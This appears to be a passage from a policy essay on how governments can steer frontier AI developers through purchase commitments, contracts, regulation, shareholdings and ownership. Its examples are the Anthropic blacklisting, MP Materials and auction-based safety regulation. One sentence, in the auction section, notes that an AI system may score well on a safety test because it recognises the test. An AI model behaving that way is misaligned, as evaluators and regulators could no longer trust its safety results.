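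A new supplier might also worry that a dispute would hurt its other business. If becoming a government supplier adds a 2 percent chance of a ban that costs the company $2 billion, the expected loss is $40 million. That raises the promise needed at 80 percent confidence from $813 million to $913 million. The increase applies mainly to companies that don't already sell to the government, because frontier developers that do sell to it face this risk already.

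Courts reduce these risks but work slowly. Anthropic waited six months after the ban for Judge Lin's final ruling, although she had temporarily blocked the measures earlier. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the harm to one company, which it called a "relatively contained risk", against the danger of judges managing how the military buys AI during a war. Anthropic could afford to wait, but a start-up that had borrowed money to build a factory might go bankrupt before it won.

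Different parts of the government may also treat the same company differently. In *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, Curi (2026) reported in early September that the administration was not entirely united on Anthropic. Two weeks later, in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, Will (2026) reported that GSA was still offering Claude to agencies for $1 per user. A promise from one department would therefore be worth less if another could stop the supplier from collecting payment.

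Other technology companies seem to share some of these concerns. Industry Trade Associations (2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeal, and OpenAI and Google employees filed another in a personal capacity. But companies have kept selling to the government. OpenAI signed its agreement on the day of the ban, which suggests that developers will accept considerable political risk for a contract that pays soon and uses a model they have already built. Under an AMC, they would have to pay for development first.

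Besides setting aside the full sum at the start, Congress could let suppliers collect a fixed payment as soon as an independent committee approved their product. They would then keep the payment even if an agency later stopped using the product. Congress could also require a court or another independent body to review any security designation before the designation could cancel a payment. The government would still need a way to refuse a supplier that really was working for a foreign power.

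Without protections like these, a frontier developer might accept a promise that covered a few months of work on an existing model, but it would have little reason to start a project lasting several years. Specialist makers of secure hardware have the most to lose, because many would have no other customer, yet their products are among the easiest to specify in a contract.

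## What buying can control compared with regulation and ownership

A developer that trusts the government to pay still decides everything the contract leaves out. The sixth premise of the argument for steering developers is that contract rights are still enough, so a government doesn't need to own any of the company.

### What contracts leave out

The parties to a contract can't foresee everything that might happen, and a court can't enforce a promise it has no way to check. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. Residual control, the right to fill the gaps, normally stays with whoever owns the buildings, machines or software.

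*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) describes a New Jersey detention centre that a company called ESMOR ran for the US immigration service. ESMOR underbid a rival partly by planning to pay lower wages. The contract specified what kinds of workers to hire, but ESMOR found it could still hire former warehouse guards. It also broke the contract by giving staff too little training, and the government did not do all it could to enforce it. When the detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

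### When a government should own the supplier

In Hart and colleagues' model, one manager runs a service such as a prison. The manager can work on cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or on improving quality. The original contract neither forbids the cuts nor pays for the improvements, so the manager and the government bargain over changes later and split any gain equally.

A manager who owns the prison can cut costs without anyone's approval and keep all the savings, while the public bears the loss of quality. But to be paid for an improvement, the manager needs a new agreement with the government and receives only half the gain.

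If the government owns the prison, the manager needs permission for both kinds of change, so the government can weigh each saving against the lost quality. But the government can also replace the manager and keep some of the manager's ideas. If it can get half of the net gain that way, the two bargain only over the other half, and the manager gets a quarter of the total.

The table applies the model to invented numbers. Effort costing $x million saves $20√x million if it goes to cutting costs, and produces improvements worth $20√x million if it goes to quality. The manager stops when another dollar of effort would bring in less than a dollar.

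| Quality lost per dollar saved | Owner | Costs saved ($m) | Quality lost ($m) | Quality improvements ($m) | Effort ($m) | Net gain ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | Private manager | 200 | 40 | 100 | 125 | 135 |
| 20 cents | Government | 40 | 8 | 50 | 10.25 | 71.75 |
| 80 cents | Private manager | 200 | 160 | 100 | 125 | 15 |
| 80 cents | Government | 10 | 8 | 50 | 6.5 | 45.5 |

The private manager cuts costs by the same amount even when the cuts do four times as much damage. With these numbers, private ownership is better as long as each dollar saved reduces the value of quality by less than about 63 cents.

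In the model, contracting out is better when cost cuts do little harm, or when improvements matter a lot and public managers have weak incentives to make them. Public ownership is better when the harm from cost cuts is nearly as large as the savings and private managers have little advantage in improving quality. Costs in the model are always lower under private ownership, but quality can be higher or lower.

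Hart and colleagues think governments should buy weapons from private companies, because new designs matter and a contract can specify how a weapon must perform. But they think governments should run the armed forces themselves. A private owner of nuclear weapons could withhold them in an emergency and demand an enormous payment. A general in a public army might try the same thing, but the government could dismiss the general on suspicion. With a private company, it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, by which time it might be too late.

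### What a purchase can reach at a frontier developer

A frontier developer resembles the weapons maker in that private companies are good at improving AI models, and a contract can specify some of a model's features or the security around it. But it also resembles the army, because much of the danger would come from decisions in situations that nobody foresaw when they wrote the contract.

The model also assumes that the government is the only customer. A frontier developer has many customers, so it has less freedom than ESMOR to cut corners on reliability, but this does little to protect people who are not its customers.

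A buyer can buy a tested product, such as better protection against model theft, but has much less influence over when the developer trains its next model. A government can refuse to buy a model that fails its test, but the developer can still release that model and sell it to everyone else.

The contract could cover those decisions too, but the developer would have a financial reason to comply only if breaking the contract cost it more than complying. Suppose the $650 million promise from the earlier example also forbids the developer to release any new model until an independent laboratory approves it. The laboratory finds a fault, and fixing it would delay the release and cost the developer $3 billion in profit. The developer would lose less by releasing the model anyway and giving up the $650 million, unless it also owed more than $2.35 billion in damages.

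A developer would want more money before accepting damages that large. If it expected a 10 percent chance of such a delay, the clause would cost it $300 million on average. Because it has only a 50 percent chance of collecting the payment, the promised amount would have to rise to $1.25 billion to cover that cost. A clause requiring it to stop development altogether would cost far more, and would be harder to write because nobody can list every warning sign in advance.

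Without such a clause, the government has to ask for the developer's agreement. Hart and colleagues imagine a private company running American foreign policy under contract. Each time the government changed its mind about a country, it would have to persuade the company to act differently, and probably pay it. A developer asked to pause during a crisis would have just as much bargaining power.

The sixth premise therefore holds for products that a government can test, but fails for decisions about training, release and stopping. A government can still influence those decisions without owning the company. Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in mid-2026, when a government stake in the company was still only an idea, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*.

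### Would an owner decide better?

Ownership would let the government make those decisions, but it might not make them well. Hart and colleagues consider self-serving politicians as well as the weak incentives of public managers. A corrupt politician may privatise too much because buyers will pay bribes to get a low price. A politician who wants to reward supporters with jobs may keep too much under public ownership.

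The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that state ownership of important technology companies reliably leads to stagnation and cronyism, even when the stake is small. That claim seems too strong, since governments often rescue or take over companies that are already in trouble.

AI developers may be especially hard for a government to take over because much of their value depends on a few people. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, describes a hypothetical conflict in which the government demands access to a model, then changes to its behaviour, and finally control of the company. Senior researchers leave, many of them already rich and free to join a rival because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. Investors become nervous, the government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats,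 and progress slows until the government owns a company that is no longer at the frontier.

As part of this scenario, jhallard expected that a public fight with the government would make it harder for a developer to raise money, yet Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share listing nine months after the Pentagon's ban. The prediction that key staff would leave is untested because the government never forced Anthropic to retrain a model or accept new managers.

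A government could also use its control to make AI less safe. The Pentagon had to bargain with Anthropic over limits on military use, whereas an owner could have ordered the company to remove them. In a related objection to public stakes in AI companies, David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in Chinese-style social control (Fortune, 2026).

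Others distrust private owners more. Schneier argues in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that both companies promised to serve humanity and then gave in to the same commercial pressures as everyone else. Even on that view, the case for nationalising Anthropic now looks weak, because it depends on markets rejecting the company, and investors plainly have not.

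### Purchase, law, shares and ownership compared

A golden share is a share that lets a government veto certain company decisions, however little of the company it owns. The table compares golden shares and ordinary minority stakes with the other three options.

| | What it can compel | Who pays | Who can refuse | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Delivery of a product that passes a test, plus any other promise the payment is large enough to secure | Taxpayers | Any developer or supplier | Nobody accepts, or a product passes without giving the benefit |
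| Legal requirement | Tests, reports, security measures or a halt, at every company the law covers | Developers, and their customers through higher prices | No company the law covers, unless it wins in court or moves abroad | The rule is weak or out of date, or the regulator can't enforce it |
| Minority stake or golden share | Whatever the terms of the shares allow, which may be nothing | Taxpayers if the government buys the shares, other shareholders if the company gives them away | The company, unless a law forces it to issue shares | The government profits from risks it should limit, or never uses its veto |
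| Full ownership | Any lawful decision the company could make | Taxpayers, who would normally owe the old owners compensation | Employees, by leaving | Progress slows, staff leave or the government misuses its control |

Laws have gaps too, and Hart and colleagues point out that any regulation can be treated as an incomplete contract. But a law can give an official the right to make one particular decision in circumstances nobody foresaw. In 2019, for example, American aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, without first needing a rule about its software. A regulator with a similar power over AI could delay a release and leave the company to make its other decisions.

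Some developers accept part of this idea. In June 2026 OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* called for a national framework based on state safety laws, with the Commerce Department's testing centre as the main federal body for frontier safety. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation.

The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI described in much more detail how federal law would override state law than how anyone would measure danger, set thresholds or choose assessors. A law needs a usable test as much as a purchase contract does, and a bad test can do more harm in a law because no company can decline to take part.

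Minority stakes vary widely in the control they give. The Trump administration obtained a golden share in US Steel as a condition of approving its takeover by Nippon Steel, according to the American Action Forum. By contrast, the 10 percent of Intel that the government acquired in August 2025 came with no board seats or voting rights, according to *Wind of change*, by betterthanrandom. The stake gives taxpayers no say in what Intel builds, but it has made them a large profit on paper. The government received the shares in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants it had not yet paid, and their price has since risen almost sixfold.

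OpenAI has discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest in decisions it makes about whether to limit OpenAI's models. If releasing a new model would add $50 billion to the company's value, approving it would add $2.5 billion to the value of the government's stake.

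The plan also depends on other companies. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* reports that Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta would have to hand over similar stakes, and scenarica's *The Shareholder's Brake* says that Anthropic has refused to discuss the subject. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would leave companies no choice by taking a one-time 50 percent stake in any AI company with more than $200 million in annual revenue. Owning half the shares could give the government real power over training and release, but would also give it a much larger financial interest in growth.

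### A price floor and a shareholding together

Governments can combine these tools in a single deal. In July 2025 the Pentagon made a multibillion-dollar agreement with MP Materials, which runs the only working rare-earth mine in the United States. Rare earths are metals used in the powerful magnets inside missiles and electric cars, and China makes about 90 percent of high-performance rare-earth magnets. Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025) note in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* that grants had not been enough to keep an American cobalt mine running when prices fell, so the Pentagon offered MP Materials protection against low prices as well.

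For ten years, the Pentagon guarantees the company $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, its most important product, which sold for an average of $51 in 2024. If the market price is $60, the Pentagon pays the other $50. If the price rises to $130, the Pentagon receives 30 percent of the $20 above the floor, or $6. It also promised that all the magnets from a planned factory, about 7,000 tonnes a year, would have a buyer for ten years.

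The rest of the deal gives the government a financial stake. The government invested $400 million in shares that, together with a right to buy more, amount to about 15 percent of the company, and it lent the company another $150 million. It also takes part of the profits above $140 million a year, measured before interest, tax and depreciation. If total profits by that measure were $200 million in a year, the government would receive $45 million.

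In return, the Pentagon gained some control over the company. Mason, Sainz and colleagues explain in *Inside the MP Materials Deal* that the company needs the Pentagon's consent to nominate foreign directors or make certain share and asset deals, and must stop selling to some foreign buyers. These restrictions mainly concern who controls the company and who gets its products. The Pentagon could list them in advance, so it did not have to take over running the mine.

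The arrangement helped attract private money. Two banks committed $1 billion for the factory, and Apple signed a $500 million agreement within days. The factory should start operating in 2028, so it is too early to say whether the deal has achieved its main purpose. In November 2025 the Pentagon went further and agreed to pay for a 49 percent share in a Saudi refinery venture with the company, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Joins MP Materials to Build Saudi Rare-Earths Plant* (2025).

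The deal has some familiar weaknesses. Only MP Materials can collect, which Kannan and colleagues think makes it harder for new mines to compete, although rivals publicly welcomed the deal. The price guarantee could also be expensive. If the company reaches its planned output of about 6,500 tonnes a year and the market price stays at $60, the Pentagon will owe it $325 million a year. The fund behind the guarantee can carry over only $750 million each year, and MP Materials has warned investors that the government will need to find more money.

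The Pentagon relied on the Defense Production Act, which it later threatened to use against Anthropic. The act allows purchase commitments of up to ten years outside the usual contracting rules if the president finds that industry can't otherwise meet a defence need in time. It could therefore suit a promise to buy secure AI hardware, which may take longer to develop than an ordinary five-year contract allows. Consent rights could also stop a foreign company from buying the supplier, a risk Britain faces with its AI chip purchases.

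A frontier developer would be much less willing to accept such terms. MP Materials was selling its main product for roughly what it cost to make, so the price floor transformed its business. Anthropic and Google have no similar need for government money, and a veto over their releases would hurt them far more than a veto over foreign directors hurt MP Materials.

### Paying for more safety than the law requires

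Under an ordinary safety law, a company has little reason to exceed the minimum. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Bornstein, Che and colleagues at the University of Maryland, proposes rewarding companies that do. Every developer must submit its model to a regulator, which blocks any model below a minimum safety score. The regulator then pairs the approved models at random, and the safer model in each pair wins a reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval.

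The researchers call this an all-pay auction because losers can't recover what they spent on safety. Each company's "bid" is its spending, and the best bid depends on how much it values the reward. Let p be the cost of reaching the legal minimum, v the value of the reward to the company, and F(x) the share of companies that value it at x or less. The company should spend

p + v × F(v) − the area under F between 0 and v

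Suppose companies value the reward at amounts spread evenly between zero and $100 million, and the legal minimum costs $200 million. The formula then simplifies to p + v²/200, in millions of dollars. A company that values the reward at $20 million spends $202 million, one that values it at $60 million spends $218 million, and one that values it at $100 million spends $250 million. Without the reward, all three would spend $200 million.

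In the scheme proposed by Bornstein and colleagues, the legal minimum standard accounts for most of the spending on safety. A company that wants to sell its model has to pay to meet that minimum anyway, so the reward only needs to cover safety above it. An advance market commitment without such a law would have to cover the whole cost. Bornstein and colleagues calculated that their scheme could raise participation by up to 15 percent and spending on safety by about 20 percent, compared with a minimum standard alone. Those figures come from a mathematical model and computer simulations, not from the behaviour of real companies.

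The model assumes that a single score can represent safety and that spending more always raises it. Both are doubtful for AI, where a system may score well because it recognises the test. Maryland Today's *Researchers Develop Market Approach to Greater AI Safety* acknowledges that the scheme would need a new regulator and safety evaluations that nobody has yet standardised. The scheme would also be awkward with only about five frontier developers, because one would have no partner in each round and the second-safest could lose by meeting the safest. The researchers suggest repeating the pairings or sharing the rewards by rank.

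### Buying first and legislating later

A government could also use a purchase to find out whether a safety measure works before requiring it by law. Legislators are often reluctant to require something that nobody has built, and companies can claim it would be impossible or ruinously expensive. A first order of secure inference devices, for example, would show what they cost, how much they slow down a data centre and whether attackers can defeat them.

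The prospect of a law can also make the purchase cheaper. In the draft specification for that device, a lone supplier needed a price of $9,000 a unit to break even on an order of 20,000. Suppose the supplier also sees a 30 percent chance that, if it succeeds, a law will bring it another $200 million in profit. That chance is worth $60 million to a successful supplier, so the break-even price falls to $6,000. The carbon removal buyers in Frontier similarly hope that government mandates will take over when their own contracts expire.

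The prospect of legislation could discourage a frontier developer from taking part in an advance market commitment. If proving that a safeguard works is likely to lead to a law that costs the developer $500 million, the developer has a reason to fail the test or not to try. A government that plans to legislate should therefore buy from outside suppliers where it can, since they would gain from the law.

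Purchases can also make laws easier to enforce. An order to stop training is of little use if the regulator can't tell whether a company has obeyed it. A promise to buy verification hardware could encourage firms to develop the means to check, though the regulator would still need the legal power to give the order.
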